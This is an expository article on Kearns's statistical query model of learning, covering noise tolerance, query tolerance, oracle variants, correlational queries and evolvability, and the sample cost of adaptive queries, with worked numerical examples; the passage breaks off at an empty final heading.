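# The Statistical Query Model: Tolerance, Adaptive Queries and the Learning Algorithms It Captures

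## Background: learning from random examples and noisy labels

The statistical query model is a mathematical model of machine learning in which the learning algorithm never sees an individual data point. It can ask only for averages over the distribution the data come from, and each answer has a small error. Kearns (1993) proposed the model in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries* as a way to learn when some training labels are wrong. It belongs to computational learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how much data and computation a learning task takes. Theorists soon also used the model to prove limits on learning algorithms. Many standard methods for fitting models to data need only averages, so a limit on what averages can achieve applies to all of those methods.

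### Targets, distributions and error

In the simplest kind of learning problem, an input x is a string of n bits that describes an object, and its label is one more bit, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". (Many authors use 1 and −1 instead, which shortens some formulas and changes nothing else.) A concept is a rule that assigns a label to every input, and the target function c is the concept that the learner has to discover. The learner does not know c, but it knows a concept class C, the set of functions from which c comes.

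For example, let n = 4 and let C be the class of conjunctions. Each conjunction is defined by a subset of the bits and outputs 1 exactly when every bit in the subset is 1. Four bits have 16 subsets, so the class has 16 members, including the conjunction of the empty subset, which outputs 1 on every input. If the target is "x₁ and x₃", the input 1011 has label 1 and 0101 has label 0.

Inputs arrive at random. The data distribution D gives each input a probability, and every example the learner receives is a pair (x, c(x)) with x drawn from D independently of the other draws. At the end the learner outputs a function of its own, the hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that it gets a fresh input from the same distribution wrong:

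error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

If the learner in the example outputs "x₁ and x₃ and x₄", its hypothesis is wrong on inputs where x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0. These are two of the 16 inputs, so the error is 1/8 under the uniform distribution, where all inputs are equally likely. Under a distribution in which x₄ is always 1, the same hypothesis has error zero. Error is always relative to D, so mistakes on inputs that never occur under D do not add to it.

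### PAC learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out the framework now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the hypothesis may have error up to ε, and "probably" means that the learner may fail with probability up to δ, since a random sample can be unrepresentative.

An algorithm PAC-learns a class C if, for every target c in C, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description, which also bounds the number m of examples it draws. Requiring one algorithm to work for every D is a strong condition, so theorists often study learning under one fixed distribution, usually the uniform one.

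A finite class C can be learned from few examples. If C has N members, it is enough to draw m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) random examples and output any member that agrees with all of them. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives a short proof. A function is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm) = δ/N. There are fewer than N bad functions, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is below δ.

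With 16 conjunctions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 58 examples, which is more than the 16 possible inputs. For conjunctions over 100 bits, it gives 724 examples, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

The recipe does not include a way to find a conjunction that agrees with the sample, and no computer can try 2¹⁰⁰ conjunctions one by one. A simple elimination procedure finds one efficiently. It starts with the conjunction of all n bits. Whenever an example with label 1 has a 0 in some position, it removes that bit, because the target cannot depend on it. In the four-bit example, 1011 with label 1 removes x₂, and 1110 with label 1 removes x₄, which leaves "x₁ and x₃". The procedure never removes a bit that belongs to the target, so the hypothesis never outputs 1 where the target outputs 0. After one pass through the data, the hypothesis agrees with the whole sample.

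### Hoeffding's inequality

Almost every argument about learning from averages rests on one fact about sampling. Take a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, draw m independent values of it, and average them. With high probability the average lies within about 1/√m of the true mean. Wassily Hoeffding published the precise version in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has it for sums; for the average of m draws with true mean μ it becomes

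Pr[ |average − μ| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is off by less than √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). For δ = 0.05 that is 1.36/√m, or about 0.14 with 100 samples and 0.014 with 10,000. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as much data. Greater confidence requires much less additional data, because δ enters only through a logarithm. If the quantity ranges over an interval of length b − a instead of 1, the bound is multiplied by b − a.

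Neither n nor D appears in the bound, so the same number of examples is enough to estimate an average whether the inputs have four bits or a million. The error of a hypothesis is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the hypothesis is wrong and 0 when it is right, so a few thousand fresh examples are enough to measure it to within a few hundredths.

Hoeffding's inequality requires choosing the quantity to estimate before drawing the sample. A hypothesis that memorises its training data makes no mistakes on that data, whatever its true error. The inequality does not apply to its training error, because the hypothesis depends on the same draws that go into the average.

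### Random classification noise

Everything so far assumes correct labels, and a single wrong label can make the elimination procedure fail. Suppose the target is again "x₁ and x₃" and one example, 0101, is mislabeled 1. The procedure then removes x₁ and x₃. Once correct positive examples have removed x₂ and x₄, no variables remain, so the hypothesis outputs 1 on every input and has error 3/4 under the uniform distribution.

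Angluin and Laird introduced the standard model of such mistakes, random classification noise. Each time the learner requests an example, the source draws x from D as before, then returns x with the correct label with probability 1 − η and with the opposite label with probability η. The noise rate η is the same for every input, and the label flips are independent across examples. The noise affects only the labels, and the learner must still find a hypothesis with error at most ε against the true target.

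The noise rate η must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 every label is a fair coin flip and carries no information. Learning gets harder as η approaches 1/2, so the definition of efficient learning with noise allows the running time to grow polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η) as well.

A short calculation shows where the quantity 1 − 2η comes from. Let d be the true error of a hypothesis. It disagrees with a noisy label either because it is wrong and the label is right, or because it is right and the label is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

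d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The target disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and any other hypothesis disagrees with more, by an amount proportional to its error. Noise therefore preserves the ranking of hypotheses but shrinks the differences between them. At η = 0.1, a hypothesis with error 0.2 disagrees with 26 per cent of the labels and the target with 10 per cent. At η = 0.4, they disagree with 44 and 40 per cent.

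From this Angluin and Laird drew the general strategy of choosing the member of the class with the fewest disagreements on the sample. The learner has to distinguish two disagreement rates that differ by ε(1 − 2η), which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) examples. For the 16 conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, that is 2,020 examples at η = 0.1 and 32,308 at η = 0.4, compared with 58 for clean labels. These sample sizes are manageable, and they still grow only logarithmically with N. But Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general.

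The noise model is mild. Angluin and Laird thought it suited cases where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, fallible one labels them. They give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches, some of which miss the hidden goods. The model does not describe a labeller who errs mostly on hard cases, or an opponent who corrupts the data on purpose.

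### Parity functions

Parity functions are the standard hard case for learning from averages. Each parity function is defined by a hidden subset of the input bits. Its value is 1 if the number of ones among those bits is odd and 0 if it is even. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model*, write the hidden subset as a vector of n bits, with a 1 at each position in the subset, so the label of x is the dot product of x with this vector, modulo 2. There are 2ⁿ parity functions on n bits, one for each subset, which is the same as the number of conjunctions.

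With n = 4 and the hidden subset {1, 3, 4}, the hidden vector is 1011, and some of the labels are these:

| Input x | Bits 1, 3 and 4 | Number of ones | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0010 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second bit never affects the label. Changing any one of the other three flips it, whatever the rest of the input is. In a conjunction, by contrast, changing x₁ makes no difference when x₃ is 0.

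### The origin of the model

By the early 1990s researchers had efficient PAC algorithms for many concept classes, but hardly any of these algorithms could tolerate wrong labels. Aslam (1995), in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*, called nearly all of them "brittle". The few exceptions each needed a separate argument. Angluin and Laird had an algorithm for conjunctions and some related formulas, others had dealt with decision lists (chains of if-then-else tests), and Robert Schapire had dealt with a class of formulas in which each variable occurs only once. The one general method, minimising disagreements with the labels, was usually too slow to run. Kearns wanted to know which efficient algorithms could tolerate noise, and whether there was a uniform way to make them do so.

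Suppose the elimination procedure runs on the 58 examples that suffice for clean data, under the uniform distribution with η = 0.1. An example eliminates x₁ wrongly if x₁ is 0 and noise has flipped the correct label from 0 to 1, which happens with probability 0.05. The chance that x₁ survives all 58 examples is 0.95⁵⁸, about 5 per cent, and more data only makes it smaller. The learner can instead compare frequencies, rather than strike out a bit at the first contradiction. Among the examples labelled 1, x₁ is 0 about 17 per cent of the time, and only because of noise, while the irrelevant bit x₂ is 0 half of the time. A learner that compares these two fractions can tell which bit to keep, and more data makes the comparison more reliable.

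Kearns turned this contrast into a definition. In the journal version of *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, his learner is "forbidden to examine individual examples" and gets information about the data only from an oracle, an imagined source of answers whose inner workings do not matter. The learner names a property of a labelled example, such as "x₁ is 0 and the label is 1", and the oracle replies with the approximate probability of that property. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, describes the model as a restriction on PAC learning that changes the learner's access to the data but not its goal.

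Kearns proved that any class that can be learned efficiently from estimated averages, without access to individual examples, can also be learned efficiently from labels with random classification noise at any rate below 1/2. The algorithm designer therefore doesn't have to consider the noise, only whether averages suffice. Kearns also found that practically every class with a known efficient PAC algorithm remained learnable under this restriction, with parity functions as the notable exception.

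Kearns presented the statistical query model at the 1993 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing. The journal version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in November 1998, after other researchers had built on the model, so researchers cite the work under either year. In 2026 SIGACT, ACM's special interest group for theoretical computer science, included the 1993 paper in its 30-year Test of Time award.

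## What a statistical query is and how a learner uses it

### The STAT oracle

A statistical query has two parts, a function φ and a tolerance τ. The function takes one labelled example (x, ℓ) and gives a number between −1 and 1. The oracle, written STAT(τ), then returns some number v that lies within τ of the average of φ over the data distribution:

|v − E[φ(x, c(x))]| ≤ τ, with x drawn from D,

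where E denotes the average. Kearns allowed only the values 0 and 1 for φ, so that every average is the probability of some event. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, use the wider range.

In the four-bit example, with target "x₁ and x₃" and the uniform distribution, let φ be 1 if x₂ is 0 and the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two of the 16 inputs qualify, so the true average is 0.125. With τ = 0.05, the oracle may return any number from 0.075 to 0.175.

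The oracle may return any number in that range. Its errors need not be random or cancel out, and repeating a query and averaging the answers does not help, because the oracle may return the same wrong number every time. If the true average is within τ of zero, for instance, the oracle may answer 0, and the learner finds out only that the average is small. An algorithm learns in this model only if it succeeds for every sequence of allowed answers, so its guarantee does not depend on where the errors come from.

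Queries may also be adaptive, meaning the learner can see earlier answers before choosing the next φ. The learner can estimate a conditional probability, which is not itself the average of a fixed φ, by querying two probabilities and dividing one by the other. The quotient is unreliable when the condition is very rare, but a random sample would also contain few relevant examples in that case.

### Efficient learning from statistical queries

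A concept class C is efficiently learnable from statistical queries if a single algorithm outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε for every target c in C, every distribution D and every ε, while three quantities stay polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of the target's description: the algorithm's running time (which also limits the number of queries q), the time to evaluate each φ on one example, and 1/τ for the smallest tolerance τ the algorithm uses.

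Without the limit on evaluation time, a learner could hide an exponentially long computation inside φ. The limit on 1/τ is there because a sufficiently precise answer can carry an enormous amount of information. With precise enough answers, one query is enough to learn a parity function. Write eᵢ for the input whose only 1 is in position i. Its label is 1 exactly when the hidden subset contains i. Let φ be 2⁻ⁱ on the example (eᵢ, 1), for each i, and 0 on every other example. If n = 4, the hidden vector is 1011 and D is uniform, the average of φ is

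(1/16) × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 11/256,

and 11 in binary is 1011. Any tolerance below 1/512 reveals the whole vector. For n = 100 the tolerance would have to be below 2⁻²⁰¹, and estimating an average that precisely would take more than 2⁴⁰⁰ examples.

The definition has no failure probability δ because the oracle's answer is always within τ of the true value, so a STAT learner cannot fail by drawing an unrepresentative sample. Kearns noted that δ could be kept for randomized algorithms, but he left it out because all of his were deterministic. The δ is needed again when the answers are estimated from a real sample.

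### Learning a conjunction with 100 queries

Suppose the target is a conjunction over n = 100 bits, the distribution is unknown, and the learner must reach error ε = 0.1. For each bit i, it asks for

pᵢ = Pr[xᵢ = 0 and the label is 1]

with tolerance τ = ε/(2n) = 0.0005. It keeps bit i if the answer is at most 0.0005 and drops it otherwise. Its hypothesis h is the conjunction of the bits it kept.

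The proof that h has error at most ε takes three steps.

1. If bit i belongs to the target, the label is never 1 when xᵢ is 0, so pᵢ = 0. The answer is then at most τ, and the learner keeps the bit. So h contains every bit of the target, and whenever h outputs 1, the target does too.
2. The only possible mistake is therefore an input with label 1 on which h outputs 0. On such an input, some bit that the learner kept is 0.
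3. The learner kept a bit only if its answer was at most τ, and the answer is off by at most τ, so pᵢ ≤ 2τ = ε/n = 0.001. There are at most 100 such bits, and the probability that at least one of the events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The argument holds for any distribution D. The learner also does not have to find the exact target. For example, if the target contains 20 bits and D is uniform, the label is 1 on about one in a million inputs, and every pᵢ is far below the tolerance. The learner then keeps all 100 bits, and its hypothesis outputs 0 on nearly every input but is wrong on only about one in a million.

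The worst allowed answers can push the error almost to the limit. Suppose the target is "x₁", and D gives probability 0.001 to each of the 99 inputs that have a single 0 somewhere after the first position, and the remaining 0.901 to the input with 100 ones. Every label is then 1, and pᵢ = 0.001 for every bit except the first. The oracle may answer 0.0005 for each of these 99 bits, which is just low enough for the learner to keep them all, and the resulting hypothesis has error 0.099. With exact answers, the learner would have output "x₁", which has error zero.

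The elimination procedure from the PAC setting also, in effect, estimates pᵢ, and it drops a bit as soon as the estimate is above zero. Kearns pointed out that this procedure almost fits the statistical query model, but its implicit tolerance is too small. The version with a threshold loosens the tolerance to ε/(2n), but it needs more than 724 examples once data replaces the oracle.

### Adaptive queries

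The learner above can write down all 100 queries in advance. Kearns also adapted a method of David Haussler's into a learner for conjunctions in which few of the bits matter, and its later queries depend on earlier answers. He did this because the first learner's tolerance, ε/(2n), shrinks as n grows, even if all the additional bits are irrelevant.

A slightly simplified version of the algorithm, with ε = 0.1 and at most k = 5 relevant bits, first queries every pᵢ as before, but with tolerance ε/(4r) ≈ 0.00086 for r = 29. It drops the bits whose answers exceed the tolerance. The target's bits remain, and every remaining bit has pᵢ ≤ ε/(2r).

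The learner then builds its hypothesis over 29 rounds. It starts with the empty conjunction, which outputs 1 on every input, and adds one surviving bit per round. It must remove false positives, which are inputs with label 0 on which the current hypothesis outputs 1. In each round, for every surviving bit j, it queries the probability that an example is a false positive and has xⱼ = 0, with tolerance ε/(8k) = 0.0025. It then adds the bit with the largest answer. The learner can't list all its queries beforehand because each round's queries depend on the hypothesis built so far.

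Let P be the probability of a false positive at the start of a round. Every false positive has a 0 in at least one of the five target bits, so adding one of these bits would remove at least P/5. Errors in the answers may make the learner choose a worse bit, but that bit removes at most 2τ = 0.005 less. As long as P is above 0.05, the chosen bit therefore removes at least P/10. After 29 such rounds, P is at most 0.9²⁹, which is less than 0.05. Each of the 29 added bits causes false negatives with probability at most ε/(2r), or at most 0.05 in all, so the total error is at most 0.1.

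Neither tolerance depends on n. With a million bits they are still 0.00086 and 0.0025, whereas the non-adaptive algorithm would need a tolerance of 0.00000005. But the number of queries grows to about 30 million.

### Oracles that behave like samples

STAT allows the same error for rare events and common ones. An average over real data is more accurate for rare events: if something never happens, every sample gives exactly 0. Feldman and colleagues therefore defined a stronger oracle, VSTAT(t), where t plays the part of a sample size. It accepts functions with values between 0 and 1 and returns a number within

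max{ 1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t) }

of the true average p. The square root is the standard deviation of an average of t independent draws that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For t = 10,000 the allowed errors are these:

| True average p | Error of VSTAT(10,000) | Error of STAT(1/√t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

VSTAT(t) is at least as informative as STAT(1/√t) and at most as informative as STAT(1/t).

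VSTAT may still return the worst answer in its range, but two other oracles answer from actual draws. 1-STAT takes a function with values 0 and 1, draws a fresh example from D, and returns the function's value on it. Yang's honest statistical query oracle takes a function and a number m, draws m fresh examples, and returns the function's average over them. Reyzin notes that a learner with honest queries again needs the failure probability δ, and that the polynomial bound applies to m instead of 1/τ. Both oracles must draw fresh examples for each query. If 1-STAT kept reusing one example, the learner could ask for one bit of it at a time until it had the whole example.

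These oracles differ less than they seem to. Averaging about t replies from 1-STAT to the same question gives an answer that satisfies VSTAT(t) with high probability. In the other direction, a learner with VSTAT can ask for the average p, receive some v, and flip a coin that lands 1 with probability v. The error in VSTAT(t) is small enough that t flips of this coin are hard to tell from t flips with the true probability p. Feldman and colleagues proved that VSTAT(O(t)), that is, VSTAT with a constant multiple of t, is enough to simulate t replies from 1-STAT. Adversarial answers thus cost little compared with one-bit answers from real samples. (All these oracles evaluate φ on one example at a time; Feldman and Ghazi (2017), in *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries*, study functions of several examples at once.)

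The definitions don't require labels. Feldman and colleagues let D be any distribution over any set, and learning a target function is the special case in which D produces pairs (x, c(x)). One of their problems without labels is the planted biclique, which comes from the search for a hidden dense block in a random graph. The learner has to find a hidden set S of k positions from random strings of n bits. With probability k/n, a string has 1s at every position in S and uniform bits elsewhere. Otherwise, all its bits are uniform.

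Let n = 1,024 and k = 64. The learner can ask for the average of each bit, which is 0.531 for positions in S and 0.5 for the rest, so 1,024 queries to VSTAT(4,096) are enough to find S. Feldman and colleagues also give a method that needs less precise answers. For every set of log₂ n = 10 positions, the learner asks how often all ten bits are 1. The probability is about 0.063 if the set lies inside S and at most 0.032 if it does not. Because both probabilities are small, VSTAT(400) can separate them. STAT would need a tolerance of about 0.0156, which is the accuracy of an average over some 4,096 samples. But this method takes more than 10²³ queries, one for each set of ten positions.

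### Correlational queries

For the next variant it is convenient to write labels as 1 and −1. A correlational statistical query asks only for E[φ(x)c(x)], the average of the label times a function of the input, again up to a tolerance τ. If φ is itself a hypothesis h with values 1 and −1, the product is 1 where h is right and −1 where it is wrong, so

E[h(x)c(x)] = 1 − 2·error(h).

A correlational query of this kind measures how accurate a guess is. A general query can also measure a property of the inputs alone, such as how often x₂ is 0.

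Reyzin credits Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, with the identity that connects the two. The quantity (1 + c(x))/2 is 1 when the label is 1 and 0 when it is −1, and (1 − c(x))/2 is the reverse. For any φ, therefore,

φ(x, c(x)) = φ(x, 1)·(1 + c(x))/2 + φ(x, −1)·(1 − c(x))/2.

Multiplying out and averaging gives

E[φ(x, c(x))] = ½E[φ(x, 1)c(x)] − ½E[φ(x, −1)c(x)] + ½E[φ(x, 1)] + ½E[φ(x, −1)].

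The first two terms are correlational queries. The last two do not involve the target at all.

In the conjunction algorithm, φ is 1 if xᵢ = 0 and the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. The terms with φ(x, −1) are therefore zero, and pᵢ is half the correlation of "xᵢ = 0" with the label plus half the probability that xᵢ = 0. For the target "x₁ and x₃" and the irrelevant bit x₂ under the uniform distribution, this gives p₂ = ½ × (−¼) + ½ × ½ = 1/8, as before.

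A learner that knows D can find the two label-free terms without the oracle, by calculation or by generating inputs from D. Combining these terms with the two correlational answers, each accurate to within τ and then halved, gives the value of the general query to within τ. So when the distribution is known, the same classes can be learned efficiently in both models. Unlabelled examples would also suffice, since the learner can use them to estimate the label-free terms.

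A learner that doesn't know D and has only correlational queries has no direct way to get those terms. For example, the correlation of "xᵢ = 0" with the label is −¼ in both of the following cases. If xᵢ is 0 half of the time and a quarter of those inputs have label 1, then pᵢ = 1/8, and keeping the bit would be a serious mistake. If xᵢ is 0 only a quarter of the time, always with label −1, then pᵢ = 0 and the bit is safe to keep.

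The example does not prove this difference between the models, because other correlational queries might still distinguish such cases. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the models differ. Halfspaces, the functions that output 1 on one side of a hyperplane and −1 on the other, can be learned efficiently under every distribution with general statistical queries, but not with correlational queries alone.

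Feldman (2011) showed in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* that the same holds for conjunctions. The proof uses the fact that a conjunction of k bits is a weighted sum of parity functions on subsets of those bits. For each set S of k bits, Feldman changes the uniform distribution by a factor of at most 3 at every input so that the conjunction of S has zero correlation with every parity on between 1 and k/3 of its bits. The oracle can then answer nearly every query as if the labels came from one fixed constant function. This answer is outside the tolerance only if the query has a noticeable correlation with a parity on more than k/3 bits of S.

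A bounded function can have correlation τ/4 or more with at most 16/τ² parities. Feldman picks a large family of sets that share at most k/3 bits with one another, so no parity on more than k/3 bits belongs to two of them. Each query can thus rule out at most 16/τ² members of the family. Since the family has more than (n/8k)^(k/3) members, a correlational learner that reaches error 2⁻ᵏ/6 or less must satisfy

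q/τ² ≥ (n/8k)^(k/3) / 16.

When k is close to log₂ n, the required error is about 1/(6n). An efficient learner should be able to reach that error, but the right-hand side grows faster than any polynomial in n.

Correlational learners can still predict conjunctions slightly better than random guessing under every distribution. In ordinary PAC learning, a technique called boosting turns any such slight advantage into arbitrarily small error. Feldman's theorem implies that no equivalent technique exists for correlational queries.

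A lower bound for correlational learners may not hold for general ones. One example is agnostic learning of disjunctions ("or" in place of "and"), where the labels need not follow any disjunction and the learner must do nearly as well as the best one. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions* (2025) lists a lower bound of 2^Ω(√n) for correlational algorithms. The strongest earlier bound it reports for general statistical queries is only quasi-polynomial, which is far smaller.

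### Evolution as correlational learning

Correlational queries also describe the feedback in a mathematical model of natural selection. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) models an organism's behaviour as a function r of its circumstances, and the best response to each circumstance as an ideal function f. The performance of r is their correlation, E[f(x)r(x)]. In each generation, mutation produces a polynomial number of variants of r, and selection favours those whose measured performance is noticeably higher, or picks a roughly neutral variant if there are none. A class is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within polynomially many generations, from any starting point. The only feedback is the performance of whole variants, which is what a correlational query measures.

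Feldman proved that, up to polynomial factors, the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can learn efficiently with correlational queries. Valiant had shown that conjunctions can evolve under the uniform distribution through mutations that add, remove or swap single bits. Feldman's theorem implies that conjunctions cannot evolve under all distributions.

The result depends on how the model scores mistakes. Suppose that r can take intermediate values between −1 and 1, as the level of a protein can, and that the penalty is the squared difference from the ideal value. The average penalty is

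E[(r(x) − f(x))²] = E[r(x)²] − 2E[r(x)f(x)] + 1.

The first term is an average over the inputs alone, which is the kind of information about D that correlational queries don't provide. Feldman showed that with this penalty, every class that is efficiently learnable from general statistical queries is evolvable, including conjunctions under all distributions.

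## Tolerance, number of queries and the data they cost

A statistical query algorithm asks q queries and needs each answer to within a tolerance τ. Without an oracle, a learner must estimate the answers from m examples. The required m depends on q, τ and whether the learner fixes its queries in advance or chooses them based on earlier answers. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (Feldman, 2016) defines separate measures for queries and samples. Query complexity is the number of queries, and estimation complexity is the number of samples needed to answer one query, which is 1/τ² for STAT(τ) and t for VSTAT(t), up to a constant.

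### Queries fixed in advance

Suppose the learner writes down q queries with values 0 and 1 before it draws any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over m examples misses the true value of one query by τ or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mτ²). The probability that at least one of the q answers is that far off is at most q times as large. Setting 2q exp(−2mτ²) equal to δ gives

m = ln(2q/δ) / (2τ²).

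All q queries share the same m examples, and m depends on q only through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, a million queries need about twice as many examples as a hundred. A learner that draws a fresh sample for every query needs q times as many examples as one that reuses the same sample.

The conjunction learner from the previous section makes 100 queries with τ = 0.0005. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives 16.6 million examples, or 1.7 billion with a fresh sample for each query. On clean data, 724 examples are enough for the elimination procedure. Some of this gap comes from using only averages, but most of it comes from the way STAT measures error.

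### Rare events need less data

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, an event of probability 1/2, whose frequency in 10,000 examples is typically off by 0.005. An event of probability 0.001 occurs 10 times, give or take 3, so its frequency is typically off by only 0.0003. The conjunction learner only has to distinguish probability 0 from probabilities above 0.001, and 10,000 examples are already useful for that.

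VSTAT(t), whose error shrinks for rare events, takes this into account. Let the learner keep a bit if the answer is at most 1/t, as it always is for the bits of the target. It must drop every bit whose probability is above 0.001. The lowest answer that the oracle may return for such a bit is

0.001 − √(0.001 × 0.999 / t),

and this exceeds 1/t once t is about 2,620. To answer all 100 queries this accurately from one sample, the learner needs t times a logarithmic factor. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that uses the variance, shows that (8/3)·t·ln(2q/δ) examples are enough, which is about 58,000. That is nearly 300 times fewer than the 17 million under STAT.

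Feldman showed that, up to a constant factor, VSTAT(t) is equivalent to an oracle whose answer v satisfies |√v − √p| ≤ τ, where p is the true average and τ = 1/√t. On the square-root scale, 0 and 0.001 are 0.032 apart, while 0.5 and 0.501 are 0.0007 apart. As a result, t must be about 4,000 to separate the first pair and 8 million to separate the second.

### How reusing a sample goes wrong

The formula for m relies on Hoeffding's inequality, so it covers only queries that the learner chooses before it draws the sample. If an adaptive learner computes all its answers from one sample, its later queries depend on that sample, and the formula can give an m that is far too small.

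An analyst has m = 10,000 examples with 1,000 features each. Every feature and every label is an independent fair coin flip with values 1 and −1, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. The analyst, who does not know this, asks for the correlation of each feature with the label and receives the sample averages. The true correlations are all 0, and with probability 95 per cent all 1,000 answers are within 0.046 of 0.

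The analyst now combines the features into a majority-vote classifier. Each feature votes for its own value if its measured correlation was positive and for the opposite value if it was negative. The analyst then uses one more query to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the same sample, and it appears to be right about 60 per cent of the time.

A sample correlation has an average absolute value of √(2/(πm)), or 0.008 for m = 10,000. The analyst chose the direction of each feature's vote to fit the sample, so each feature votes correctly on about 50.4 per cent of it. Over 1,000 votes, the lead of the correct label averages 8 votes, with a random spread of √1,000 ≈ 32. By the normal approximation, the lead is positive with probability 0.6. For a query fixed in advance, an average over 10,000 examples would be off by more than 0.014 only one time in twenty. The average here is off by 0.1,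 although only one of the 1,001 queries depended on earlier answers.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a version of this example with normally distributed features. The false correlation grows in proportion to √(q/m), so a learner that reports plain sample averages needs m proportional to q, which is no better than drawing a fresh sample for every query. The paper also points to Kaggle competitions, where entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on the same hidden test set. A final evaluation on unused data often shows that entrants have overfitted to that test set.

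### Short menus and few rounds

Many learning algorithms choose their queries adaptively, but only from a limited set Q. Kearns observed that one sample of size about log(|Q|/δ)/τ² is enough to answer every query in Q, whichever ones the learner asks. In the voting example, Q contains a classifier for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to set the votes. With 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees an accuracy estimate only to within 0.19, so the error of 0.1 is within the bound.

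The adaptive conjunction learner of the previous section makes 29 million queries, but the set of queries it could make is much smaller than for an arbitrary adaptive algorithm making that many. With a million bits, each query in its 29 rounds depends only on the bits already in the hypothesis, at most 28 of them, and on one candidate bit. There are about e³³³ such queries, and one sample of 27 million examples is enough to estimate all their answers to within 0.0025. Kearns drew a fresh sample for each round, since the queries within a round do not depend on one another. This takes 48 million examples for 29 rounds, compared with 48 trillion for a fresh sample for each query.

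If q queries come in r rounds and each round depends only on the answers from earlier rounds, about r·log(q)/τ² samples are enough. Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this without knowing where the rounds begin. It holds r small samples and one larger holdout sample. It answers each query from the current small sample and compares the answer with the holdout's, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two disagree, it reports the holdout's value, with noise, and moves on to the next small sample. The algorithm therefore uses up a sample only when overfitting has occurred. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes a way to bound the number of rounds in advance by inspecting the program that will analyse the data.

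### Noisy answers

Queries are harder to answer accurately when the analyst has no fixed list to choose from and no limit on rounds. Dwork and colleagues found that adding random noise to the answers helps. In the voting example, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.04 to each of the 1,000 correlations makes their signs depend mostly on the noise, and the vote's apparent accuracy falls from 60 to 52 per cent.

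In the same example, if the added noise has size σ, well above 1/√m, the false correlation of the vote is about 0.64·√q/(σm). More noise reduces it, but σ cannot be much larger than τ, or the answers would be too inaccurate. With σ ≈ τ, the false correlation stays below τ once m is about √q/τ², so the required sample size grows with the square root of the number of queries instead of the number itself.

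To cover every possible analyst, not just the voting one, Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy, a property that computer scientists had devised to protect the people in a data set. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any output. Whatever an analyst computes from private answers is also private, including the next query. That query therefore depends so little on any single example that it cannot fit the sample much better than it fits the distribution.

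Their mechanism adds independent noise to each answer and needs about √q/τ^(5/2) samples, up to logarithms. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) sharpened the analysis in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* and reduced this to √q/τ². At τ = 0.01, that is a tenfold reduction.

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and then Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient mechanism can accurately answer many more than m² adaptive queries from m samples, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attack gives every possible data point a secret key and encrypts each query's value at that point with its key. The mechanism has keys only for its own m data points, so it cannot decrypt the query's values on the rest of the distribution. At a fixed tolerance, answering q adaptive queries thus takes on the order of √q samples, compared with log q for queries fixed in advance. *Publicly-Verifiable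 Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) relies on this exponential gap.

An algorithm with unlimited computing time can answer more than m² queries. When the data points are strings of n bits, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues answers q adaptive queries with about n·log(q)/τ⁴ samples, but it takes time proportional to 2ⁿ, the number of possible strings.

All these results assume that the samples are independent. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies correlated data, where even one query can be impossible to answer accurately. For example, a source that returns all zeros half of the time and all ones otherwise has a true average of 1/2, but any dataset drawn from it has an average of 0 or 1, however large the dataset is.

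### The 2026 results

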